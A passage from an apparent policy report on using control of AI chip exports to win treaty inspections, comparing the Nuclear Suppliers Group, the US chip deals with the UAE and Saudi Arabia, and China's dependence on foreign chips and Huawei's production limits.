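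South Korea badly wanted nuclear power and could not easily build the reactors itself. Pakistan needed parts that many factories made, so no single supplier could delay its programme for long by refusing to sell. The type of good also affects how much a supplier can ask for. A reactor needs fuel and maintenance for decades, which gives its supplier continuing influence, while a buyer can run a chip for years without returning to the manufacturer.

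The small number of suppliers mattered only because they cooperated. France was one of very few countries selling reprocessing plants, and its offer alone could have defeated the American effort. French opposition also kept the whole group from adopting full-scope safeguards in the 1970s. Pakistan built its enrichment programme in the seventeen years between the first talks and the Warsaw statement. An agreement among chip suppliers could also come too late to affect the states that matter most.

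Buyers also had to believe that they would receive the goods if they complied. The exemption for existing contracts may have helped, because it showed them that a change of policy would not cancel sales already agreed, though it also reduced the suppliers' leverage over states such as India. American policy has since made such promises harder to believe. A commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS (2019) argues that the United States has repeatedly punished adversaries that took steps to limit their nuclear programmes, and that this will weaken its future sanctions.

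These conditions made pressure effective in South Korea, but the country was also an American ally that relied on American troops for its defence. Miller found that dependent states were the easiest to deter, so reactors alone may not explain the result. China does not depend on the United States in this way.

### The nuclear powers did not inspect one another

The biggest difference between the NSG and a treaty on AI is who must accept inspections. The Warsaw condition applies only to non-nuclear-weapon states. The nuclear powers that helped write it did not have to accept full-scope safeguards, and no buyer gained the right to inspect them in return.

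They took care to protect this position. Stewart found that one of Britain's three stated aims in 1975 was to keep the guidelines from affecting its status as a nuclear-weapon state. In the early 1990s, when the group was drafting rules for equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses, Britain's defence ministry worried that suppliers might apply them to nuclear-weapon states too, which could have made it harder to buy parts for Britain's own weapons.

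Some inspected states resent the arrangement. Brazil has refused to sign an additional protocol, partly because it would require more of non-nuclear-weapon states while the nuclear powers, in Brazil's view, are not keeping their promise to disarm. In 2011 the suppliers compromised on exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology by accepting Argentina and Brazil's mutual inspections under ABACC as an alternative until the two countries sign additional protocols. Jonas and colleagues credit those inspections with persuading the suppliers.

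China's position on AI is closer to the Soviet Union's in 1975 than to Argentina's in 1991. The Soviet Union had its own nuclear industry and had refused to open its facilities to the IAEA, arguing that Western powers might exploit the information. It still worked with the United States to set up the NSG and to run it for the rest of the Cold War. Both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and one reviewer in the ISSF discussion even says they "colluded".

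The United States and China could do something similar with AI if China becomes a major exporter of advanced chips. Together they could require buyers to accept inspections, and neither could easily undercut the other. But the arrangement wouldn't require either country to open its own data centres, so they couldn't check each other's training runs. The NSG is a closer model for American dealings with states that import nearly all their advanced chips, such as the Gulf monarchies that have accepted conditions to get them.

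## What did the UAE and Saudi Arabia accept in return for AI chips?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia promised investment in the United States, reporting, and safeguards against diversion of the chips in return for advanced American chips. The main Gulf buyers are G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Both countries accepted foreign checks on equipment inside their own borders, which is evidence that control over chips can sometimes secure consent to such checks. But the published conditions concern who gets the chips and who uses them. They do not limit what anyone may train or give either Gulf state the right to inspect anything in the United States.

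### The deals from May 2025 to July 2026

On 15 May 2025, President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with 1 gigawatt. According to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus and operate it with American partners. The governments reserved its computing power for American "hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies) and other approved cloud providers. They also agreed to strengthen "know-your-customer" checks, which cloud companies use to establish who is really renting their machines.

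The UAE also promised to invest in, build or finance American data centres "at least as large and as powerful" as its own, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the visit. It agreed to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to prevent diversion, the passing of technology to anyone the exporting government has not approved. Saudi Arabia's headline promise that month was to invest $600 billion in the United States, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the Saudi visit.

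The official statements on the UAE deal did not specify the number of chips. Reuters' sources said the UAE might be allowed to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. Two months later, in a statement to The National (2025), the UAE's ambassador was still talking about efforts "to get chips moving". By October, Washington had reportedly approved exports to American customers in the UAE, but AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, found few public details.

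The US Commerce Department approved sales to the Gulf companies G42 and Humain on 19 November 2025 (Pietsch, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, 2025). Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 chips. The approvals came during the Saudi crown prince's visit to Washington, when the US and Saudi Arabia also signed a "Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership" (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’*, 2025). Saudi Arabia raised its investment pledge to nearly $1 trillion, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Strengthening the U.S.*

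The UAE's position improved sharply on 10 July 2026, when BIS issued a new rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Three groups in the UAE can now receive advanced chips without a licence:

- government agencies, including the armed forces
- G42 and its cloud company, Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

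The rule sets no limit on quantity. The final recipient and every end user must be on the approved list, and other buyers in the UAE still need a licence. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, calls this restriction an "advanced-computing carve-out" from an otherwise generous rule.

The approval held by G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep it. The rule does not define what becoming an American company involves, and it does not cover Saudi Arabia.

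### How many chips have arrived?

The announcements mix permissions, plans and working machines, which is why their numbers are easy to misread.

| Date | Recipient or site | Quantity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | UAE as a whole | 500,000 chips a year | Reported by unnamed sources |
| November 2025 | G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents | Licensed |
| November 2025 | Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents | Licensed |
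| July 2026 | Approved recipients in the UAE | No limit | No licence needed |
| August 2026 | Humain | AMD systems, number not stated | Operating |
| October 2026 | Humain | About 27,000 Nvidia chips | Planned |
| December 2026 | Abu Dhabi campus | Two buildings for 200 megawatts | Built, not yet in full operation |

The clearest evidence of delivery comes from Saudi Arabia, where systems using AMD's MI355X chips were serving Humain's customers by August 2026 (TradeArabia, *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026). In October, Humain's next Nvidia expansion was still a plan, for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts of capacity. The first chips were due in the last quarter of 2026 and a newer generation in 2027 (EconoTimes, *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA*, 2026). Of the 84 megawatts, 50 are for an unnamed American customer (The National,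 *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026).

*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December that the Abu Dhabi campus had two completed buildings for its first 200 megawatts. The site was only then starting commissioning, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Humain's plan works out at about 3.1 kilowatts per chip. At that ratio, 200 megawatts would support around 64,000 chips, nearly twice what G42's 2025 licence allowed. This is an estimate of capacity, and none of the announcements gives the number of chips installed.

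The 200 megawatts now built are 4 percent of the 5 gigawatts announced for the campus, and the rest is less certain. In September, six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans after Iranian attacks made it reconsider how and where to build critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

### What are the conditions, and who checks them?

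| Condition | Who checks | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Security and reporting requirements for G42 and Humain | BIS | That they exist, but not what they contain |
| Only approved recipients and end users of licence-free chips in the UAE | Exporters, with BIS enforcing the rule | The list of approved organisations |
| Know-your-customer checks at the Abu Dhabi campus | The two governments are to develop the checks together | The general aim |
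| American companies' role in running the campus | No checker named | A general promise |
| Emirati investment in American data centres | No checker named | The promise to match capacity |
| G42 and Core42 becoming American companies | BIS | The deadline, but no test |

The security and reporting requirements could be the most important of these for verification, and the public knows least about them. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* calls them "rigorous" and promises that BIS will monitor compliance continuously. It also says BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", so the details may not have been settled when the department announced the approvals.

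It is also unclear how far those requirements still apply to G42. BIS can attach conditions to a licence, but G42 no longer needs one for new chips. The July rule does not replace those conditions with a security standard or a duty to report how the chips are used, although the unpublished parts of the 2025 agreement might.

BIS has an export control officer in the UAE and works with local authorities to monitor trade in sensitive American goods. The rule describes the UAE as a regional leader in export controls, but it contains no findings on how G42 handled the chips it was licensed to buy, so outsiders cannot use it to judge the company's compliance.

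Most of the protection against China comes from limits on customers. The Commerce Department's statements and the White House's account of the UAE deal do not mention Chinese equipment. The Saudi agreement is similarly vague, promising to protect American technology "from foreign influence", in White House wording quoted by AGSI. Mattone (2026) reports in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* that critics of the July rule feared Chinese companies would rent the Emirati chips. A list of approved recipients is a poor defence against this, because a company that rents a chip never receives it. The November remote-access rule now covers large rentals of this kind, but an operator has to know who is behind each account to obey it.

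The published texts do not set out specific penalties for breaking the Gulf agreements. BIS could use its usual powers to refuse licences, fine companies or put them on the Entity List, and it could withdraw G42's special status. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, stress that approval for licence-free chips does not override other restrictions on end users and uses. Cutting off future shipments would be a serious threat to companies that want each new generation of chips, but it would not stop them using chips already installed. It would also hurt the American companies using the same sites, and Washington would be punishing a military partner and a major investor. The Gulf companies might reasonably doubt that Washington would cut off shipments, at least over a minor breach.

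### Could an outsider tell what the chips are training?

Nothing in the published conditions lets an outsider confirm this. Customer checks identify who is renting a chip, not what it is computing.

If G42 bought all 35,000 chips that its 2025 licence allowed, it could use them to perform 10^25 operations in just over eight days. A training run of that size would break one of the limits that treaty designers have proposed. This estimate uses the earlier figure of 4 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip and assumes that the chips are only as fast as an H100, which understates the speed of a newer generation. Unless the unpublished reporting terms cover training, the run would not breach any known condition of the deal.

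A company that runs a data centre can see its power use, network traffic and customer accounts, so American operators could probably recognise a large training run. How much access they will have is uncertain, though. The Commerce Department announcement describes the campus as "operated in partnership with several US companies", while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick says in the same document that American companies "will operate the data centers". Neither statement obliges them to report training to a government.

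Even if they did report it, the evidence would satisfy US officials more than anyone else. Chinese officials have little reason to trust an American company's account of what an American ally is doing.

The conditions are also almost entirely one-sided. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE-US* (2025) describes "joint commitments" to protect technology, but the published terms do not give Emirati inspectors access to American data centres. The promise to match investment is the only published term that depends on computing capacity in the United States. Enforcing it would require comparing the size and power of data centres in both countries. An investor's accounts might be enough for that, and they would contain nothing about training.

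These arrangements are therefore a form of end-use monitoring, in which a supplier tracks its goods after the sale. Like item-specific nuclear safeguards, they do not cover what the buyer gets from other suppliers. This already matters in Saudi Arabia, where Huawei offers cloud services.

### Why did the Gulf states agree?

The participation condition used earlier for China was B + qS ≥ C + F. Two of its terms almost disappear for the Gulf states. The United States did not offer to restrain its own AI development, so B, the value of verified American restraint, is zero. The deals expand AI in the Gulf instead of limiting it, so F, the progress a state gives up, is close to zero as well. If I is the net cost of the promised investments, a Gulf state agrees when

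qS ≥ C + I

S, the value of the extra chips, is very high because neither country can make advanced AI chips and both have committed to large data centres. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) describes the region as having placed a huge bet on Nvidia. The cost I is also lower than the headline figures, since a sovereign wealth fund that finances an American data centre expects a return.

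The Gulf states could turn to Chinese chips instead, but that alternative is weak. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* notes that China has made inroads in the region and cites a report that Huawei's Ascend 910C runs AI models at 60 percent of an H100's speed. A Gulf government could use such chips for some services, but it would struggle to build a leading AI industry on them. Having that option still gave the Gulf states some bargaining power, because one American aim in these deals was to keep the region's digital infrastructure from depending on China. CSET warns that the time to do this may be running out.

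Security ties reduce C, the harm from disclosure. The United States named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, and the two militaries are working to operate together more easily. A government that shares military plans with Washington has less to fear from an American official who counts its chips. The planned data centres are also largely commercial, and American companies will be among their main users.

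The military relationship also makes it hard to say what the UAE gave in return for the chips. BIS justified the July rule partly by citing the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* treats the new access as a reward for that help, and *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also connects it to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. The United States chose to use its leverage for investment and an alliance, and the UAE's largest increase in access came after a war, without published inspection terms.

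### Too weak or too intrusive?

American critics mostly think Washington asked for too little. Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted Lutnick to testify about the July rule and its risks to national security, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). In the rule, Washington promises to "favorably review" chip applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with the Trump family. Whatever the motive for that promise, a buyer has less reason to comply when favourable treatment doesn't depend on compliance.

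CSET is more sympathetic to the partnerships but finds "significant gaps" in governance and oversight. It argues that without better oversight and continuing leverage, the data centres could end up "technically American, but strategically unaligned". It wants the United States to turn separate deals into a common framework with formal oversight.

Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, disputes criticism of the July rule, calling some of the commentary "inaccurate" and arguing that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Closer ties could give American officials and companies a better view of what happens in Emirati data centres. But Core42 benefits directly from the rule, and outsiders cannot test his argument without published compliance data.

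The terms also raise a sovereignty objection. The UAE has agreed to align its security regulations with those of the United States, and American officials decide which companies on its territory can receive advanced chips freely. Its leading AI company has been told to become American or apply again for access. A Gulf citizen could fairly ask who controls infrastructure that their government is paying for. CSET lists "approaches to AI sovereignty" among the matters American policy has yet to settle. The UAE has avoided calling the terms concessions, and its foreign ministry speaks of cooperation and shared interests.

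Publishing the security terms and adding independent inspections would answer many of the American critics, but would also make the UAE's loss of control more visible and perhaps harder to accept.

### A client's consent and a rival's

The Gulf deals are good evidence that access to chips can sometimes win a government's consent. The UAE's ties to China had limited its access to American chips under President Biden. It then accepted American security standards, customer checks and a role for American operators, which it probably would not have done if it could have bought equivalent chips elsewhere. South Korea gave way to its nuclear suppliers when it was in a similar position. Governments might use the same approach to bring many chip-importing states into an agreement, including states that would otherwise become places to hide AI training.

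The deals are much weaker evidence about China. A Gulf state that lets in an American inspector reveals information to its main protector, whereas China would reveal it to its main rival. China also has its own chip industry. Most importantly, the Gulf states did not have to give up any AI progress, because they could still use the monitored chips for training. A treaty that limited training would require far more, and if F were large, even a Gulf state might refuse it.

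Washington also tried to reduce its doubts about G42 by asking the company to become American, which would put it more firmly under American law and make foreign inspection less necessary. China would not let Huawei or Alibaba do the same, so an agreement with Beijing would have to work between companies and governments that remain rivals.

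## How much does China still depend on chips from the United States and its allies?

China gets most of its AI computing power from American chips, but it depends on them less than the Gulf states do because it can also make its own. In 2026 the Chinese government blocked most of the H200 chips that the US government had approved for sale to China.

Estimates of this dependence can seem contradictory because they measure different things. Market share is based on chips sold in China. Annual output is the computing power a company adds each year, and installed stock is all the computing power China can already use. China's capacity to make the next generation of chips is separate from all three and will largely determine how long the dependence lasts.

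### Huawei's market share and Huawei's output

In the first half of 2026, Nvidia supplied 34 percent of the AI chips sold for Chinese data centres and Huawei supplied 28 percent, according to figures from the market research firm IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 44 percent fewer chips than a year earlier, while nine of the eleven Chinese makers that IDC tracks shipped more. According to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in mid-2026 that the company's share had been about 95 percent before the export controls.

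Huawei looks much weaker in figures from Epoch AI, which estimates that the company will make less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The IDC and Epoch figures can both be true, because IDC counts chips sold in China, while Epoch counts computing power made for the whole world.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips shipped in China, January to June 2026 | 572,000 | 678,000 |
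| Chips made for all markets, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Average computing power per chip, in H100-equivalents | 0.59 | 3.9 |
| Total computing power, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each does about a seventh as much computing.

Market share does not show which company added more computing power inside China. IDC did not specify which Nvidia chips it counted, or whether they included the B200 and B300, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell there, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). An H20, the weak chip that Nvidia designed for China, is worth about 0.15 of an H100, and a B200 is worth about 2.5, by the conversions in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. Nvidia's 678,000 chips therefore added about 100,000 H100-equivalents if they were all H20s, or 1.7 million if they were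 all B200s. Huawei's shipments come to roughly 340,000 H100-equivalents, about three times Nvidia's total in the first case and a fifth of it in the second.

In August, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecast that Chinese chipmakers would capture nearly 90 percent of China's high-end AI chip market this year, whereas IDC's figures imply a share of at most 66 percent. The two firms may define the market differently, which is another reason not to use market share as a measure of leverage.

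### What China can already use

ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Where the computing power comes from | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
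| Chips rented in other countries | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

If nearly all the rented chips are American, American companies designed about two-thirds of the total. The smuggling figure is especially uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, almost 50% higher than ChinaTalk's figure.

ChinaTalk published a second estimate under the same title, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which works backwards from the computing power that Chinese AI models need. It also reaches 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation finds a minimum of 558,000 and then assumes that China uses only 20 percent of its stock at any time. At 30 percent, the total would be 1.9 million.

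Washington has much more leverage over the rented chips than over those already in China. It can try to cut off access to the rented ones, and the November rule on remote access gave it the legal means to do so for large customers. It cannot recall the chips in China, which will keep working until they wear out. Nvidia will not service smuggled chips, but other engineers may be able to repair them.

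### What limits Chinese production?

Memory is currently the tightest limit. Before American controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) took effect around the end of 2024, Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks. Epoch AI expects this supply to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to mass-produce HBM, so Huawei has had to build its chips around whatever memory it can get.

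| Huawei chip | Estimated number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, cheaper memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Foreign memory therefore goes into about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips. Because the 910C has a higher rated speed than the 950, the chips with foreign memory supply about two-fifths of Huawei's computing power. Epoch describes its smuggling estimate as highly speculative, but most of the foreign memory in the table comes from other years' supplies, and Huawei cannot count on replacing it.

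Huawei can reduce this dependence by accepting slower memory, as it did with the 950PR, which moves data in and out of memory at half the speed of the 910C. The slower speed matters less when a model is processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data, than when it is generating the reply.

Analysts disagree about how quickly Chinese memory will improve. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* puts CXMT three to four years behind the leaders. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts China one generation behind and reports that CXMT plans the next generation, HBM4, for 2027. Epoch thinks the gap is two generations.

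Process technology, which determines how small a fab can make its transistors, is a more lasting limit. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. To close the gap, SMIC would need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which the Dutch company ASML cannot sell to China. This makes process technology the limit on Chinese output that depends most directly on an allied supplier. CEIAS thinks China's own EUV prototypes are probably far from reliable, and Epoch does not expect China to produce usable machines until after 2030.

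SMIC's alternative, exposing each wafer several times, raises costs and the risk of defects, which larger pieces of silicon are more likely to contain. Epoch calculates that if 70 percent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre AI chips with the same density of defects would. By the same formula, cutting a chip's area from 665 to 400 square millimetres raises the yield, or the share of chips that work, from 18 to 35 percent. Huawei cut each of the two main pieces of silicon in its AI chips by about that much between the 910C and the 950, and Epoch thinks the likely reason was yield. Yield depends only partly on foreign supply, because fabs improve with practice as well as with better tools, and Huawei gets plenty of practice from making phone chips.

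All this affects the performance of the finished chips. Huawei's Ascend 950 is about half as fast at arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's current B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950 at four-bit arithmetic, and Epoch expects the gap between the two companies' best chips to reach about 17.5 times in 2027.

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its newest system joins up to 8,192 in one fast network, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack. Data travelling between distant chips shares links that can become congested, so the system works well only if software keeps most of the traffic local. Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to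 Nvidia chips. Exporters have no control over this weakness in software, and Chinese laboratories are now helping Huawei fix it.

The label "Chinese-made" can also be misleading. A teardown of Huawei's 910C found processor silicon from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC in 2024 through another company, in breach of the export controls.

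Allied firms still legally supply one type of equipment that Huawei needs. Huawei plans to fit more transistors into a chip by stacking two layers of circuits, and to use this method in its AI chips from 2030. Companies such as Besi in the Netherlands make the machines that bond the layers, and export controls do not cover most of these machines. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Governments could make these machines another chokepoint, though China has already bought some and is developing its own.

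### Output in 2028 and 2030

Epoch's projections depend mainly on how much HBM Huawei can get.

| Scenario | Huawei's output (H100-equivalents) | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 880,000 | Less than 4 percent |
| 2028, only Chinese HBM | About 1 million | About 1 percent |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM | About 11 million | About 11 percent |
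| 2030, very fast growth in Chinese HBM | 12 to 18 million | 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's output in 2028 |

The 2028 scenario with only Chinese HBM assumes that CXMT raises its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. It also assumes that Huawei's share of those wafers falls from 75 to 65 percent as other Chinese chipmakers compete for them. Epoch calls the smuggling scenario implausible because it would cost more than $40 billion. The 2030 scenario assumes that Chinese companies process 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30 percent of them for HBM.

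The 1 percent figure understates what China could make without imports, because it leaves out chips with slower memory and chips from Alibaba, Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers. In 2026, Huawei's chips with either kind of Chinese memory total 990,000, or about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which is roughly 2 percent of Nvidia's output.

Comparing China's chip production with Nvidia's helps show who is ahead, but it is a poor way to judge whether China can manage without foreign chips. According to ChinaTalk's figures, there are about 1.8 million H100-equivalents in China. Even at the 1 million a year that Epoch projects for 2028, Chinese production would add more than half that amount annually.

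Estimates of Chinese capacity are higher when they count processors instead of finished chips. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at SemiAnalysis (2025), identifies high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the bottleneck. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million processor dies (the bare pieces of silicon) in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 AI chips for lack of HBM. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) describes how China might make even more processors, with SMIC doubling its capacity and Huawei using smaller dies and advanced packaging. Extra processors would add little to Epoch's projections unless Chinese memory production grows much faster than Epoch expects or Huawei makes many more chips without HBM.

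Huawei would remain far behind Nvidia even under a very generous estimate of its finished chips. McGuire tests a case in which Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, double his central estimates. Huawei's output would still fall from about 4 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. McGuire wants the export controls to stay, but the assumptions in this case favour the other side. IDC's half-year count suggests that his central estimate of 1 million chips for 2026 was a little low.

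### The H200s that stopped in Hong Kong

Early in 2026, Grunewald forecast that China would acquire computing power equal to about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips during the year, with a 90 percent range of 150,000 to 600,000. Legally imported Nvidia H200s would supply about 60 percent of that total, and Huawei chips made in China about 25 percent. Smuggled chips and Huawei Ascend chips made illegally abroad would supply the rest.

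If a B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s, as ChinaTalk estimates for the closely related B200, the forecast implied about 480,000 H200s. In early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

Only a small number of Nvidia's H200 chips reached mainland China. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, AsiaOne reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, which would be about 96,000 chips at an assumed price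 of $25,000 each. The company then said it had stopped shipping the chips, without explaining why.

The forecast was therefore roughly right about how many H200s would be available, but wrong about whether China would let them in. Its estimate for Huawei also seems to have been too low. A quarter of the forecast total is about 200,000 H100-equivalents, while Epoch now expects Huawei to make 880,000, although the two estimates may convert chips differently and Epoch's figure includes some chips that use foreign parts. China may end up with about as much new computing power as Grunewald predicted, but with much more of it from Huawei.

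### More computing power, or any advanced training at all?

The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have about two-thirds as much computing power as all the chips Huawei will make this year. Chinese companies want them, but Beijing, which is trying to reduce the country's reliance on American technology, has been willing to leave them in a warehouse. A chip shortage gives the supplier leverage only if the buyer's government is unwilling to tolerate the shortage.

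Training one advanced model takes a small share of China's computing power. ChinaTalk's demand-based estimate includes a training cluster of about 128,000 H100-equivalents, less than 5 percent of the total stock. At the speed assumed earlier, that cluster could perform 10^25 operations in just over two days and 10^27 in about seven and a half months. The rest mostly runs finished models for users or sits idle. The American chips already in China could fill seven such clusters, so a complete halt to imports would not stop China from exceeding most of the training limits that treaty designers have proposed.

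Training entirely on Chinese chips is harder. On paper, Huawei's 2026 output could also fill almost seven of these clusters, but the failed DeepSeek run shows that chips can fall far short of such figures in practice. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models in July. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs. If that continues, the United States will lose most of whatever leverage it still has over whether China can train advanced models.

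The United States will keep much more leverage over the number of chips China can get. With fewer chips, Chinese companies can serve fewer users and run fewer experiments, and they will struggle more to keep up as the leading models grow. McGuire estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows 4.2 times a year. At that rate, a cluster that could complete a leading run in three months today would need more than a year to complete next year's, unless better algorithms reduced the work. Over several years, a chip shortage could leave China able to train models that are advanced by today's standards but well behind the best models of the time.

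China's outside option, going without a treaty, is therefore poor but usable. In the participation condition, S is the value that Beijing itself places on the extra chips. Beijing turned down most of the H200s when the offer did not require inspections of Chinese data centres, so the same chips would be even less attractive with inspections attached.

S may not be close to zero, for two reasons. First, James reports that each Chinese company must keep most of its American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 H200s, outside the mainland. Beijing may therefore have expected its companies to use many of the chips abroad, and the November rule makes that harder. Second, the H200 is ageing. Beijing has not had to decide whether to refuse hundreds of thousands of B300s, each equivalent to several of Huawei's best chips, and Congress may soon forbid such an offer.

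## Would China accept inspection in exchange for chips?

No government has offered China chips in return for inspecting its data centres. The closest tests are Washington's decisions in 2025 and 2026 to let Nvidia sell China two chips, the H20 and the H200, on commercial terms. Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20 and rationed the H200. It said it objected to the H20 because someone abroad might be able to track the chip or turn it off. Some treaty designers want AI chips to have those features.

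### The H20 and the question of back doors

Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to fall below American performance limits, but in April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for it, and sales stopped. In July Washington said it would grant licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the change as part of the trade deal in which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets. He also told CNBC that the H20 was not even America's third-best chip, and that the aim was to sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack".

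Two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates data security, summoned Nvidia. In a public notice, the regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It told Nvidia to explain the risk of back doors in the H20 and to submit evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and the regulator published no proof that they did.

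In August, Washington approved H20 sales in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. That month, an account linked to Chinese state television called the chip "neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced, nor safe". Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials were urging companies to avoid it, especially for government work. The Financial Times reported that some Chinese leaders had found Lutnick's remarks insulting. In September, the same regulator reportedly told large companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

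The security complaint may have been sincere or a pretext for helping Huawei. Either way, a tracking bill that Congress had not passed gave the regulator enough grounds to complain. This is evidence against the plan to put verification features into exported chips and hope that buyers accept them. It is weaker evidence against a treaty, because the regulator objected to features that a foreign government might secretly use against Chinese owners. Under a treaty, Chinese engineers could examine a jointly designed meter, and American data centres would have to use it too.

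### The H200 needed two permissions

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The chips had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China so that the government could collect its 25 percent tariff. The licences also required the laboratory tests and customer checks described earlier. None of these terms entitled American officials to find out what a Chinese company was training.

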